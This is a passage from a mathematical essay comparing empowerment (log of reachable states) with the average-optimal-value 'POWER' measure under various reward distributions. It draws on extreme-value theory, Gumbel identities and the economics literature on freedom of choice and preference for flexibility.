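This is a *logistic function*, the S-shaped curve that statisticians use to turn any number into a probability. We can recover N by dividing the best-of-N value by its distance from 1. For example, the 4-state doorway has a value of 0.8, which is 0.2 short of 1, and 0.8/0.2 = 4.

A logistic curve bends upwards below its midpoint and downwards above it. Here the midpoint is at 0 bits, where N is 1 and the value is 1/2. An agent can always reach at least one state, so only the upper half of the curve applies, and that half is *concave*, meaning that it gets flatter as E grows. If B is the best-of-N value, the slope is

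dB/dE = ln 2 × B(1 − B),

which is largest when B is 1/2. The slope is about 0.17 per bit at one state, 0.11 at four and 0.01 at sixty-four.

### Averages can disagree

The flattening makes no difference when an agent compares single states, but it matters when someone averages or adds scores. Suppose one plan gives counts of 4 and 4, and another gives 64 and 1. The table compares these plans with two other uneven pairs.

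| Counts | Mean empowerment (bits) | Mean best-of value, uniform rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 2 | 0.800 |
| 16 and 1 | 2 | 0.721 |
| 64 and 1 | 3 | 0.742 |
| 1,024 and 1 | 5 | 0.7495 |

Mean empowerment ranks (64, 1) above (4, 4), and the mean best-of value ranks it below. Going from 4 states to 64 adds 4 bits, while going from 4 states to 1 loses only 2. The same changes raise the best-of value by 0.185 and lower it by 0.3. Replacing 64 with a larger number cannot reverse the best-of ranking, because a count of 4 is already within 0.2 of the ceiling, so the gain would always be smaller than the 0.3 loss.

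Mean empowerment treats (64, 1) as equivalent to (8, 8), because the mean of two logarithms is the logarithm of the geometric mean, and √(64 × 1) = 8. The mean best-of value treats (64, 1) as equivalent to about 2.9 states in each place. The two measures therefore disagree about whether (64, 1) is better than each equal pair from (3, 3) to (7, 7).

Two measures rank all averages alike only if one is a straight-line function of the other. The empowerment of 2 states is exactly halfway between that of 1 state and that of 4. With uniform rewards, the expected best reward from 2 states is 0.667, while the halfway point between the values for 1 and 4 states is 0.65. For the two measures to agree on averages, every doubling of N would have to add the same amount to the expected best reward. Whether it does depends on X.

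### Two stops on a route

An agent that plans ahead may add up the scores of the states it passes through, as in the alternative to greedy maximisation that Mohamed and Rezende mention. For example, one route could pass through two rooms with 4 reachable states each, and another through a junction with 64 reachable states and then a dead end with 1. The junction route has the higher total in bits, 6 against 4, but the rooms have the higher total best-of value, 1.6 against 1.48.

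The two totals measure different things. If the agent makes a separate choice at each stop, it can produce 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of outcomes in the rooms and 64 × 1 = 64 on the junction route. Total empowerment is the logarithm of the number of combinations. The total best-of value is the average total reward of an agent that collects one reward for each choice.

The reversal therefore depends on rewards adding up across the two stops. If each whole combination instead had its own independent uniform reward, the expected best reward would be 16/17 for the rooms and 64/65 for the junction route, and the two measures would again give the same ranking. Such rewards would suit a goal like setting a combination lock, where getting half the digits right has no particular value.

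An agent that has to stop permanently at one place along the way would settle in the best of the 64 states at the junction, with an average reward of 0.985. Neither total applies to such an agent.

### Two agents in one environment

The counts can also belong to two agents. In one arrangement, each agent can reach 4 states. In the other, one agent can reach 64 states and the other only 1. The unequal arrangement has the higher total empowerment, but the equal one has the higher total average optimal value.

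If 8 states are divided between two agents, total empowerment favours an equal split, since (4, 4) gives 4 bits and (7, 1) gives 2.8. The best-of values also favour the equal split. But in total empowerment, doubling one agent's count always makes up for halving the other's, so a large enough gain for one agent can outweigh leaving the other with no choice. With best-of values and bounded rewards, there may be no gain large enough to outweigh that loss.

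Neither total was designed to measure fairness, which some economists treat as a separate question. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001), a survey of how economists rank collections of options, describes a theorem by Laurence Kranich in which four axioms imply that the inequality between two people is the difference between their numbers of options. That difference is 63 for (64, 1) and 0 for both (4, 4) and (1, 1), so the index measures only equality and not how much freedom the two people have.

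Under one of Kranich's axioms, removing options that both people share leaves the degree of equality unchanged. Barberà and colleagues find this axiom less plausible than some of the others. The axiom makes the gap between 101 options and 102 as serious as the gap between 1 and 2, whereas the second gap is much larger under both empowerment and the best-of value.

### Uncertainty about the map

Suppose an agent has two maps of its surroundings and considers them equally likely to be right. A safe region has 4 reachable states on both maps. A risky region has 64 on one map and is a dead end on the other. Mean empowerment is higher for the risky region, while the mean best-of value is higher for the safe one.

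Salge and colleagues define average empowerment over the possible states of the world for an agent that knows which state it is in. They also give an inequality under which an agent that cannot tell has at most this average empowerment, and possibly zero. Consider two buttons that open two different doors, where the map determines which button opens which door. An agent with the right map has 1 bit of empowerment. For an agent that doesn't know which map is right, either button opens each door half the time, so its choice doesn't change the odds and it has 0 bits. Not knowing the map also lowers its average reward from 2/3 to 1/2.

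Not knowing the map doesn't always put the agent at a disadvantage in the risky region. If there are 64 action sequences, each leading to its own state on the good map and all leading to the dead end on the bad one, the agent's empowerment is 3 bits whether or not it knows the map. It can choose the sequence that is best on the good map, since its choice makes no difference on the bad one.

When the next state is uncertain, Turner and colleagues define the power-seeking action as the one with the higher average POWER over the possible next states. If each region leads directly to terminal states, its POWER on each map is the best-of-N value, so choosing the safe region is the power-seeking action by their definition. An agent that maximised average empowerment would choose the gamble instead.

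Here, the choice that is better on average is also better for most goals, which is not always the case. If the four safe states are the same on both maps and rewards are uniform, going to the safe region is better for about 63% of reward functions.

### Counting options in economics

Economists have debated a similar question about *opportunity sets*, the sets of options from which a person can choose. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for comparing how much freedom such sets offer. Ryan (2012), in *Freedom of Opportunity*, a set of survey slides, states them compactly:

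- Any two sets with only one option each offer the same freedom.
- A set of two different options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more freedom.

Together with transitivity, these axioms require sets to be ranked by their number of options. Two single options, a and b, offer equal freedom. Adding c to both shows that {a, c} and {b, c} also rank equally, so exchanging one option for another makes no difference. Since a series of such exchanges can turn any set into any other of the same size, all sets of the same size rank equally. The second axiom makes two options better than one, and adding the same further options to both sets shows that an extra option always helps.

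Pattanaik and Xu call simple counting a "naive principle". Their third axiom is the easiest to doubt, because a second train to the same town adds little to a set that already contains one, but may add a lot to a set that contains only a bus to somewhere else. According to Ryan, Pattanaik and Xu later proposed grouping similar options and counting the groups. Klemisch-Ahlert's *Freedom of choice* (1993) compares counting with rankings based on the range of the options, which treat options as points in space. A new option adds nothing to the range if it lies between those already available. On a grid, an extra reachable cell in the middle of the reachable area would therefore not increase the range, though it adds to empowerment.

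In a deterministic environment, empowerment gives the same order as Pattanaik and Xu's theorem. The theorem provides only that order, which scoring sets by N, log2 N or N/(N+1) would all produce, so it does not settle whether (64, 1) is better on average than (4, 4). The logarithm comes from also requiring the scores for separate choices to add together.

### Valuing flexibility

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered someone who chooses a set now and will choose one item from it later. If they already know what they will want, a set is worth as much as its best item, so combining two sets is no improvement on the better one. Kreps allowed the combined set to be strictly better than either. For example, someone booking a restaurant who doesn't know whether they will want fish or steak on the night would prefer one that serves both.

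A person with preferences of this kind chooses between sets as if they considered several possible future tastes, took the value of the best item in the set for each taste, and added up the values. Average optimal value has the same form, with reward functions in place of tastes. Kreps infers the possible tastes from a person's choices between sets, whereas Turner and colleagues start with a distribution over reward functions. The thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* includes a case even closer to the restaurant booking, in which a human tells an AI system its objective only after the system has started acting. Until then, the system maximises its expected performance over the objectives it might be given.

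The flexibility a set offers generally depends on which items it contains, as well as how many. An item that would never be anyone's favourite adds nothing, while one that suits a common taste may add more than a dozen others. Independent random rewards remove this difference by giving every state the same chance of being the favourite. The best-of-N value then satisfies all three of Pattanaik and Xu's axioms, so ranking sets by flexibility gives the same order as ranking them by size.

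Barberà and colleagues describe a link in the other direction. Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe used Kreps's theorem to show that many rankings by freedom can be interpreted in terms of possible tastes. The ranking must never put a set below one of its subsets, and any option that adds freedom to a set must also add freedom to that set's subsets. Counting meets both conditions, and one way to interpret it is to imagine a different possible taste for each option, with that option ranked first.

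Kreps's approach also gives a reason for averaging. Nehring (1999) studied people who choose an action without knowing which opportunity set it will lead to, as the agent with two maps does. An axiom that expresses a preference for "more opportunities in expectation" characterises people who value an action by the average value of the best item they will be able to choose. For the agent with uniform random goals, that average is 0.8 in the safe region and 0.742 in the risky one.

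### What the extra options are for

The case for counting is strongest if freedom matters in itself. Barberà and colleagues give the example of a person who prefers x to y but would rather choose between them than be given x. Similarly, a person who stays at home by choice has a freedom that a person locked in the same house lacks, even if both would have spent the evening there. On this view, it is reasonable to count the sixty-fifth option even though the agent is unlikely to choose it.

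The case for the best-of value is that people want options in order to use them. An agent with 65 equally promising states has a 1 in 65 chance of preferring the 65th, and even then the next best is usually almost as good. Turner and colleagues share this view. They consider POWER better suited to Markov decision processes than empowerment is, because POWER is based on optimal value.

Researchers on empowerment count an agent's options, but they mostly justify this by saying that options are useful. Salge and colleagues value preparedness as a stand-in for an organism's prospects of survival and reproduction. This justification leaves the logarithm in empowerment open to challenge in a way that valuing freedom for its own sake would not. If an animal's prospects level off once it has a few good places to go, a gamble between 64 places and a dead end leaves it worse prepared than 4 places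 for certain, even though the gamble has higher average empowerment.

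## Reward distributions under which the best-of value grows like a logarithm

The best-of-N value can rank averages the same way empowerment does only if it rises by the same amount each time N doubles. Uniform rewards don't meet this condition, but another choice of X might, even if the rewards are still independent and identically distributed.

### How fast the best reward grows

When N is large, the growth of the best-of value depends mainly on how quickly the chance of a reward above x falls as x rises (the upper tail of X). The table compares six distributions in different units, so only the pattern along each row matters. The last column gives the fixed number of states that has the same average best-of value as an even chance of 64 states or 1. Under empowerment, that number is 8.

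| Reward of each state | Best-of-N value | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 64 | N = 1,024 | Equivalent of 64 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0 | 1 − 0.9^N | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 7.6 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | N/(N+1) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.985 | 0.999 | 2.9 |
| Normal, mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | roughly √(2 ln N) for very large N | 0 | 1.03 | 2.34 | 3.25 | 5.1 |
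| Exponential, mean 1 | 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N | 1 | 2.08 | 4.74 | 7.51 | 9.4 |
| Gumbel | 0.577 + ln N | 0.58 | 1.96 | 4.74 | 7.51 | 8 |
| Power law, tail proportional to 1/x² | √N | 1 | 2 | 8 | 32 | 20.3 |

The value in the first row is close to 8 only by coincidence. With 1,024 states instead of 64, the equivalent under empowerment rises from 8 to 32, but under the two-valued reward it stays at 7.6, because 64 states were already almost certain to include one with the higher reward.

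Standard normal rewards are unbounded, but each doubling of N adds less to the expected best reward than the one before. The first doubling adds 0.56, and the tenth, from 512 states to 1,024, adds about 0.20. The square-root formula, √(2 ln N), is accurate only for very large N. At 64 states it gives 2.88, while the true value is 2.34.

The formula for exponential rewards can be derived by imagining N alarm clocks, each of which rings after a random, exponentially distributed time with a mean of 1. The first ring comes after 1/N on average. The exponential distribution is memoryless, so the wait for the next of the remaining N − 1 clocks averages 1/(N−1), and so on until the last clock, which takes a further 1 on average. The time of the last ring is the highest of the N draws, so the average highest draw is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. For large N, this sum is close to ln N + 0.577, so each doubling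 adds almost exactly ln 2, or about 0.693, whereas going from N = 1 to N = 2 adds only 0.5.

An exponential tail is enough for the expected best of N draws to grow logarithmically when N is large, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Bhatt, Li and Samorodnitsky (2021), in *Extreme Bandits using Robust Statistics*, study how to search for the highest reward among several random sources. If the chance of a reward above x falls in proportion to e^(−λx) for large x, the expected best grows like (1/λ) ln N. If it falls in proportion to x^(−λ), with λ above 1, the expected best grows like N^(1/λ).

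Power-law growth also implies a power-law tail. *A Simple Point Estimator of the Power of Moments* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2017) proves that the logarithm of the highest of N draws, divided by ln N, converges to a positive constant 1/ρ exactly when the tail falls like x^(−ρ), up to a factor that varies more slowly than any power of x. For normal, exponential and Gumbel rewards, the ratio converges to zero.

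When rewards are non-negative, doubling N can at most double the best-of-N value, because the best reward among 2N states is at most the sum of the best rewards in each half. *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues, 2023) states the general rule that the best-of-N value divided by N never rises as N grows. The rare reward with probability 0.001 comes close to this limit, because 16 times as many states can make its best-of-N value about 15.5 times as high.

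These growth rates determine how many options are worth paying for. Skufca and ben-Avraham consider a hiring committee that finds it worthwhile to interview 10 candidates when candidate quality is normally distributed. They calculate that if the cost of an interview fell tenfold, it would be worthwhile to interview 70. Under the other formulas in the table, the same cut raises the number from 10 to 32 for uniform quality, 95 for Gumbel, 100 for exponential and about 950 for the power law.

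### The Gumbel identity

The Gumbel distribution is the one case in the table where every doubling adds exactly the same amount. In its standard form, the probability of a reward of at most x is

F(x) = exp(−e^(−x)).

Under the standard Gumbel distribution, high rewards are about as likely as under an exponential distribution with mean 1, since the chance of exceeding a large x is close to e^(−x). Very low rewards are rare, and only about 0.06% fall below −2. The mean is Euler's constant, about 0.577, and the standard deviation is about 1.28.

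The best of N independent draws is at most x with probability F(x)^N. For Gumbel rewards,

F(x)^N = exp(−N e^(−x)).

Since N equals e^(ln N), the factor N can move into the inner exponent:

F(x)^N = exp(−e^(−(x − ln N))) = F(x − ln N).

For every N, the right-hand side is exactly the original distribution shifted up by ln N. The best of N Gumbel rewards therefore has the same shape and spread as a single one, and its mean is 0.577 + ln N.

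The best-of value grows logarithmically because the reward distribution has an exponential tail. Raising a high threshold by ln 2 halves the chance that any one state's reward exceeds it, and doubling the number of states offsets that reduction.

A change of units turns this mean into empowerment. Subtracting 0.577 from every reward and dividing by ln 2 gives

best-of-N value = log2 N.

In these units, each doorway's expected best reward equals its empowerment. The POWER formula gives the same result, although Turner and colleagues define POWER only for bounded rewards. The reversals in the averages disappear too.

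Economists use the same identity in logit models, a standard way to predict which of several options people will choose. Such a model gives each option i a known value V_i plus a random Gumbel term that stands for tastes the economist cannot observe. Multiplying the distribution functions, as above, gives

P(best utility ≤ x) = exp(−e^(−x) × (e^(V_1) + … + e^(V_N))),

so the expected best utility is 0.577 plus the logarithm of the sum of the e^(V_i). If all the known values are 0, the sum is N and the expression reduces to 0.577 + ln N. Empowerment in a deterministic environment is thus, up to units, the average benefit that a logit model assigns to a choice among N options that look equally good from outside.

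### What the expected maxima determine

The Gumbel distribution is the only solution if the match has to hold for every N. To see why, consider the gain from one more state. Papadatos (2016), in *On sequences of expected maxima and expected ranges*, gives a general formula from which it follows that

best-of-(N+1) value − best-of-N value = ∫ F(x)^N (1 − F(x)) dx.

The integrand is the probability that the first N rewards are all at most x and the new one is greater than x. Where F(x) = u, it equals u^N (1 − u). The gains therefore shrink slowly if F stays near 0.9 over a long range of x, but become negligible after a few states if F is near 0.2 over most of the range.

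Papadatos credits Joseph Kadane with observing that the gains are therefore the *moments* of a measure on the interval from 0 to 1, meaning the averages of 1, u, u², u³ and so on, weighted by how long F stays near each u. A measure on a bounded interval is determined by its moments, so the complete list of gains determines how long F stays near each level. This fixes the whole curve except for its position on the x axis, which is fixed by the expected value of a single draw.

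The theorem has an older and more concrete form. If someone draws n rewards and sorts them, each rank has an expected value. Hoeffding (1953), in *On the Distribution of the Expected Values of the Order Statistics*, proves that these n expected values, given equal weight, approach the original distribution as n grows. For rewards uniform on [0, 1], they are evenly spaced at 1/(n+1), 2/(n+1), and so on up to n/(n+1).

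The expected maxima are enough to compute the expected values at all the other ranks. Suppose the expected best of one, two and three draws is 0, ln 2 and ln 3. Three draws contain three pairs. The highest draw is the better one in two of these pairs, and the middle draw is the better one in the third, so the middle draw averages 3 ln 2 − 2 ln 3, or about −0.12. The highest averages 1.10, and since the three averages sum to zero, the lowest is about −0.98. The gap between the highest and the middle is wider than the gap between the middle and the lowest, which reflects the long upper tail of the Gumbel distribution.

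Arnold and Meeden (1975), in *Characterization of Distributions by Sets of Moments of Order Statistics*, credit Hoeffding with the result for the full set of ranks, and Chan, Konheim and Pollak with showing that certain subsets suffice. Papadatos describes a later improvement by Theodore Hill and Marcus Spruill, who proved that the expected maxima for some values of N are enough if the reciprocals of those values add up to infinity. This condition holds for the even numbers but not for the powers of two, whose reciprocals (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) add up to 2.

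Papadatos also shows how to recover the distribution from a desired sequence of best-of-N values. For ln N, the result is the Gumbel distribution shifted down by 0.577. Shifting the reward changes the intercept and rescaling it changes the slope, so the best-of-N value equals a + b ln N for every N if and only if X has a Gumbel distribution with the corresponding location and scale. Among independent, identically distributed rewards with a finite mean, only these make the best-of value rank every average as empowerment does.

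The condition "for every N" is essential. Doublings alone do not single out the Gumbel distribution, as a formula in *Max-semistable extremal behavior of AR(1)-processes connected with Bernoulli convolutions* (2026) makes it possible to show. The formula is

F(x) = exp(−e^(−x) ν(x)),

where ν is a positive function that repeats at regular intervals. The rest of the argument is a derivation made here. If ν repeats every ln 2, then squaring F moves the distribution up by exactly ln 2, so every doubling of N adds the same amount. One valid choice is ν(x) = 1 + 0.1 sin(2πx/ln 2). Its density swings repeatedly between roughly a tenth of the Gumbel density and twice that density, yet its expected maxima satisfy the logarithmic rule at 1, 2, 4, 8 and every further power of two.

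By the uniqueness theorem, this distribution must depart from the rule somewhere in between, but it does so by no more than about a millionth. Even if the two measures agreed to several decimal places, we could therefore infer little about the detailed shape of X.

Within this family, only the Gumbel shape remains if both doubling and tripling must shift the entire distribution. The function ν would then have to repeat every ln 2 and every ln 3. According to a remark in *Max-Semi-Selfdecomposable Laws and Related Processes*, such a function must be constant if the ratio of its two periods is irrational, which leaves only a shifted Gumbel distribution.

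The two measures rank single states the same way whenever X is non-constant and has a finite mean, so this does not require the Gumbel distribution either.

### Bounded rewards with a limited number of states

No bounded distribution can match the logarithm for every N. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best-of-N value can rise by at most 1, while log2 N has no upper limit. To match the logarithm up to 64 states, the value would have to rise by the same amount with each of six doublings of N, so each doubling (one bit) could add at most 1/6.

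Up to a chosen number of states, however, a bounded distribution can match exactly. The simplest example covers up to 3 states. Let each state have a reward of r with probability p and 0 otherwise. The second and third states then add

r p (1 − p) and r p (1 − p)².

To match the natural logarithm, the gain from one state to two must be ln 2, and the gain from two to three must be ln 3 − ln 2 = ln 1.5. Dividing the second gain by the first gives 1 − p = ln 1.5/ln 2 = 0.585, so p = 0.415 and r = 2.855. The expected best reward is then 1.185 for one state, 1.878 for two and 2.284 for three, which is exactly 1.185 + ln N.

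The best-of value stops matching the logarithm at the fourth state. Each gain from this distribution is 0.585 times the one before, so the fourth state adds 0.237, whereas the logarithm increases by ln(4/3), or 0.288.

Three possible reward values extend the match with the logarithm to 5 states. Each state has a reward of 0 with probability 0.270, 1.489 with probability 0.546 and 4.154 with probability 0.184. The second through fifth states add 0.693, 0.405, 0.288 and 0.223 to the best-of value, the same increases as in the logarithm. The sixth state adds 0.179, while the logarithm increases by 0.182.

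The same method works for any limit K. The derivation, again made here, combines Kadane's condition with Carathéodory's theorem, a standard result about averages. Only K − 1 gains have to match, and each level u of the distribution function contributes to them in the fixed proportions 1, u, u² and so on. The Gumbel distribution produces the right gains by mixing a continuous range of levels. By the theorem, some mixture of at most K − 1 of these levels, with suitable positive weights, produces the same gains.

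If a distribution function takes only finitely many levels between 0 and 1, the reward has finitely many possible values. A level u with weight w becomes a flat step of length w/(u(1 − u)), which is the gap between two neighboring rewards. In the first example, the single level is 0.585 and its weight is ln 2, so the two rewards differ by 2.855. With K − 1 levels there are at most K possible rewards, all finite. Choosing the levels well roughly halves the number needed, which is why the match up to 5 states requires only two levels and three rewards.

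Every finite environment limits the size of its reachable sets. In the example with three doors, no reachable set contains more than 69 states, so some bounded distribution gives every doorway a POWER equal to a fixed multiple of its empowerment plus a constant. Saturation is therefore unavoidable only as N grows without limit. Within a given environment, a bounded distribution does not by itself prevent the two measures from agreeing on averages.

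When rewards are rescaled so that the highest is 1, each bit adds 0.243 to the best-of value in the version for 3 states, but only 0.167 in the version for 5. The distribution also has to change whenever the largest reachable set grows, although it is hard to see why an agent's likely goals should depend on the size of its environment. The construction shows that the match is mathematically possible but gives no reason to expect agents to have such goals.

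### Whether goals should have a ceiling

The technical reason for bounding rewards is to ensure that the average optimal value exists, which requires only that the reward distribution have a finite mean. This excludes distributions with very heavy power-law tails. If the tail falls no faster than 1/x, the expected reward of a single state is infinite, so the shutdown doorway and the 64-state doorway both have infinite value and the measure cannot rank them. Gumbel and exponential rewards are unbounded but have finite means, so the measure still works for them.

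Ignorance about the agent's goals does not determine the reward distribution either. Every distribution with independent, identically distributed rewards treats all states alike, so symmetry between states does not narrow the choice. Turner and colleagues call the uniform distribution the *maximum-entropy* choice, meaning that it has the greatest uncertainty and in that sense assumes the least. That is correct for rewards between 0 and 1. If the observer instead fixes only the mean of a non-negative reward, the maximum-entropy choice is exponential, and if they fix the mean and the variance, it is normal. Depending on what the observer takes as known, the best-of value therefore levels off (uniform), grows almost like a logarithm (exponential) or grows more slowly than a logarithm (normal).

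An exponential tail is a specific assumption about goals. Under Gumbel rewards, about one state in a thousand has a reward above 6.9, and about one in a million has a reward above 13.8. Each further thousandfold increase in rarity raises the threshold by about another 6.9. Under uniform rewards between 0 and 1, the corresponding thresholds are 0.999 and 0.999999, so a one-in-a-million state is hardly better than a one-in-a-thousand state.

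Which of these is more plausible depends on the kind of goal. If an agent wants a room at a comfortable temperature, many states satisfy that goal almost completely, so searching for a better one soon gains little. If it wants as much of something as possible, an exceptional state may be far better than a good one. The single distribution X has to represent the mixture of such goals that the observer expects.

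Experience with real searches does not clearly favour the Gumbel distribution. Bhatt and colleagues describe applications, such as repeated attempts at a hard optimisation problem, in which rewards may have light or heavy tails. Citing earlier work, they warn that the limiting distributions of extreme-value theory, which include the Gumbel, often fail to describe payoffs even approximately. They restrict their analysis to unbounded rewards because, with bounded rewards, any method that keeps trying every source eventually comes close to the maximum, which makes their long-run criterion trivial. This is a reason to study unbounded rewards but not evidence that goals have them.

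A better argument for the Gumbel distribution is that comparisons don't change when the modeller splits every state into the same number of parts. Suppose each state becomes ten, each with its own independent reward. With Gumbel rewards, every best-of value rises by ln 10, so comparisons between averages stay the same. With uniform rewards, an even chance of having 64 original states or 1 available is equivalent to having 2.9 original states before the split, but only about 2.1 after it. An observer who regards the level of detail as arbitrary may prefer the Gumbel distribution for this reason. However, splitting only some of the states, such as shutdown, changes comparisons even with Gumbel rewards.

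Gumbel rewards can also arise from normally distributed ones. *Noise-induced phase slips, log-periodic oscillations, and the Gumbel distribution* (2014) sets out the theory of extreme values, in which the best of many normal draws, suitably shifted and rescaled, approaches a Gumbel distribution. If each state stands for many finer outcomes with normally distributed rewards, and the agent can pick the best of them, the states' rewards will be approximately Gumbel. Uniform rewards do not have a Gumbel limit, because the best of many uniform draws clusters just below 1.

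Another difficulty is that doubling every reward doubles a goal's influence on the average without changing the agent's preferences or behaviour. A small share of goals can therefore dominate the average when the distribution has a long tail. For the power law in the table, the best of 64 rewards has a mean of 8 but a median of only about 5.4. The distortion is slight for Gumbel rewards, where the mean is 4.74 and the median is 4.53.

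Rescaling each goal so that its worst state in the environment scores 0 and its best scores 1 would remove the effect, since no score could then exceed 1, whatever distribution the rewards came from. But the rewards would no longer be independent, because each state's score would depend on the rewards of all the others.

For some questions, it makes no difference whether rewards are bounded. If X is continuous, each state is equally likely to be the best, so the best of 64 states beats the best of 4 others for 64/68 of all goals, or 94%, whether rewards are uniform, normal or Gumbel. The distribution does determine how much better the larger set is on average, which affects the measures when options carry a penalty or their number is uncertain. In those cases, the amount added by each doubling of the number of states, over the range of counts that can occur, matters more than whether rewards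 have a ceiling.

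## Goals that treat states unequally or tie their rewards together

So far, we have assumed that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. Most real goals violate this assumption, because similar states tend to be about equally good and some states matter to many more goals than others. Without it, a larger reachable set can have a lower average optimal value than a smaller one, even in a deterministic environment.

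### States that share a reward

Suppose one door leads to 100 terminal states and another leads to 2. The 100 states differ only in where a robot comes to rest, and no goal depends on that, so all 100 share one reward, drawn uniformly. The 2 states behind the other door each get their own draw.

Behind the first door, the agent gets the shared reward whatever it does, which averages 0.5. Behind the second, it can take the better of two draws, which averages 2/3. But empowerment is higher behind the first door, at log2 100 = 6.64 bits, than behind the second, at 1 bit.

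If the reachable states fall into G groups, and the states in each group share one reward drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the expected best reward is G/(G+1), regardless of the groups' sizes. With a sensor that could distinguish the groups but not the states within them, empowerment would fall to log2 G bits and the two measures would agree again. But to choose that sensor, the designer has to know which differences matter to the agent's goals, and empowerment was meant to work without that knowledge.

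Rewards can also be similar without being identical. Suppose they are standard normal and every pair has correlation ρ. Each reward is then the sum of a part common to all states and an individual part, and only the individual part affects which state is best. The expected best reward is therefore √(1−ρ) times what it would be for independent rewards. With a correlation of 0.9, the best of 64 states averages 0.74, which is between the values for 2 and 3 independent states. If every pair of states in the environment has the same correlation, this factor is the same everywhere and changes no comparison. The ranking of two doors can reverse only if the rewards behind one are more strongly correlated than those behind the other.

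*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a robot decides which of two interfaces a person can use for three steps. One is a board of seven switches that have nothing to do with the person's goals. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which allows 8³ = 512 histories, or 9 bits. The other lets the person move to any one of four goal states at any of the three steps, or to none. That allows only 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 histories, or 3.70 bits, but the person can reach whichever of the four goals they have. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore give them the board of switches.

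This version of empowerment counts whole histories, but counting only final states gives the same ranking, with 64 board settings (6 bits) compared with 5 final states (2.32 bits).

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also study *goal revelation*, the information that an observer gains about an agent's goal by watching what happens. They prove that it never exceeds empowerment. In a deterministic environment with independent uniform rewards, the two are equal for an agent that heads for its favourite reachable state. Each of the N reachable states is equally likely to be the favourite, so the agent's final state conveys log2 N bits about its goal. Behind the door to 100 states with a shared reward, the agent has no reason to prefer one state to another, so its final state need not reveal anything about its goal. Empowerment there is still 6.64 bits, because it counts the 100 states as distinct even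 though their rewards are always equal.

### One wanted state

Rewards can depend on each other in the opposite way, so that a high reward for one state rules out high rewards for the rest. Suppose an observer knows that the agent wants exactly one of the 69 terminal states in the three-door example but has no idea which. The wanted state has a reward of 1 and all others have 0. A doorway that leads to N terminal states then has a POWER of N/69, the chance that the wanted state is among them.

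The shutdown doorway scores 0.014, the 4-state doorway 0.058 and the 64-state doorway 0.928. Each additional state adds the same amount until the agent can reach every state that might be the wanted one. An even chance of 64 states or 1 is therefore worth as much as 32.5 states for certain, compared with 8 under empowerment and 2.9 under independent uniform rewards. The rewards here are bounded too, so the gradual levelling off in earlier examples depended on the rewards being independent as well as on their upper limit.

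If the observer knows which state the agent wants, the number of options may not matter. Turner and colleagues point out that POWER depends on the chosen distribution over reward functions, and that a terminal state has the highest possible POWER if it is the only state with a reward. To generalize about unequal goals, they take a distribution and consider every version of it made by swapping rewards between states. They prove that if one state's options include a copy of another's, the first state has more POWER than the second in at least as many versions as it has less.

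If we take an agent that wants only shutdown and vary which single state it wants, we get 73 versions, one for each state. The 64-state doorway has higher POWER than the shutdown doorway in 64 of these versions, lower POWER in 1, and equal POWER in the other 8.

The same count shows that the door with 2 states rarely has a higher average best reward than the door with 100. Two of the 102 terminal states have their own draws, and the other 100 share one. There are 5,151 ways to choose the two states with their own draws. The larger set has the higher average in 4,950 of them, the sets tie in 200, and the smaller set has the higher average in 1, the arrangement described above.

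The reversal may still be likely in practice. Turner and colleagues note that counting versions weights them all equally, although some may be more probable than others. The 100 states share a reward because they are all resting places for the same robot. It is much less plausible that one of those places would have its own reward while the other 99 shared theirs with a state behind the other door.

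### Switches with separate rewards

Some dependent rewards bring the two measures closer together. Suppose an agent controls k two-way switches and can set all of them before it collects any reward. Each position of each switch has an independent reward, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent receives the sum of the rewards for the positions it chooses.

For each switch, the agent takes the better of two draws, which averages 2/3. Its best total therefore averages 2k/3. An agent that set the switches at random would average k/2, so the gain from being able to choose is

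2k/3 − k/2 = k/6.

As with the panel of light switches, empowerment is k bits, so the gain is exactly one sixth of the empowerment. With another distribution X, every switch still adds the same gain, equal to the best-of-2 value minus the mean. For standard normal rewards, this gain is 0.56 per switch.

The measures also agree on averages. Suppose a panel has 20 switches, of which j can move and the rest are stuck. Each stuck switch contributes 1/2 on average, so the average optimal value is

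20 × 1/2 + j/6 = 10 + j/6.

This is linear in the empowerment, which is j bits. An even chance of having 6 working switches or none is therefore worth the same as having 3 for certain. Likewise, an even chance of being able to reach 64 states or only 1 is worth the same as being able to reach 8 for certain, as it is under empowerment.

If each joint setting instead had its own uniform reward, the expected best reward would be 2^k/(2^k + 1), and the gain over a random choice would stay below 1/2. With 20 switches, the gain would be almost 0.5, compared with 3.33 when the rewards add up.

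Additive goals therefore give a second way to get a logarithmic measure. When every state has its own independent reward, matching the logarithm exactly for every N requires Gumbel rewards, which have no upper limit. With the switches, the reward on each part can stay between 0 and 1, though the maximum total is k, which rises with each new switch. The settings also share many of their rewards. For example, two settings of six switches that differ in one position share five of their six draws. If the 64 totals had the same distribution but were independent, the best would average about 4.6 instead of 4.

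The match is exact only when every part has the same number of positions. The table shows four ways an agent's goals might divide the same 64 states into parts, with an independent uniform reward for each position in each part.

| Parts that make up the 64 states | Empowerment (bits) | Best total | Total from a random choice | Gain from choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six switches with 2 positions | 6 | 4.000 | 3.0 | 1.000 |
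| Three dials with 4 positions | 6 | 2.400 | 1.5 | 0.900 |
| Two dials with 8 positions | 6 | 1.778 | 1.0 | 0.778 |
| One dial with 64 positions | 6 | 0.985 | 0.5 | 0.485 |

Empowerment is 6 bits in every row, but the gain from choosing is more than twice as large in the first row as in the last. This gain depends on how many separate things the agent cares about, as well as on how many states it can reach.

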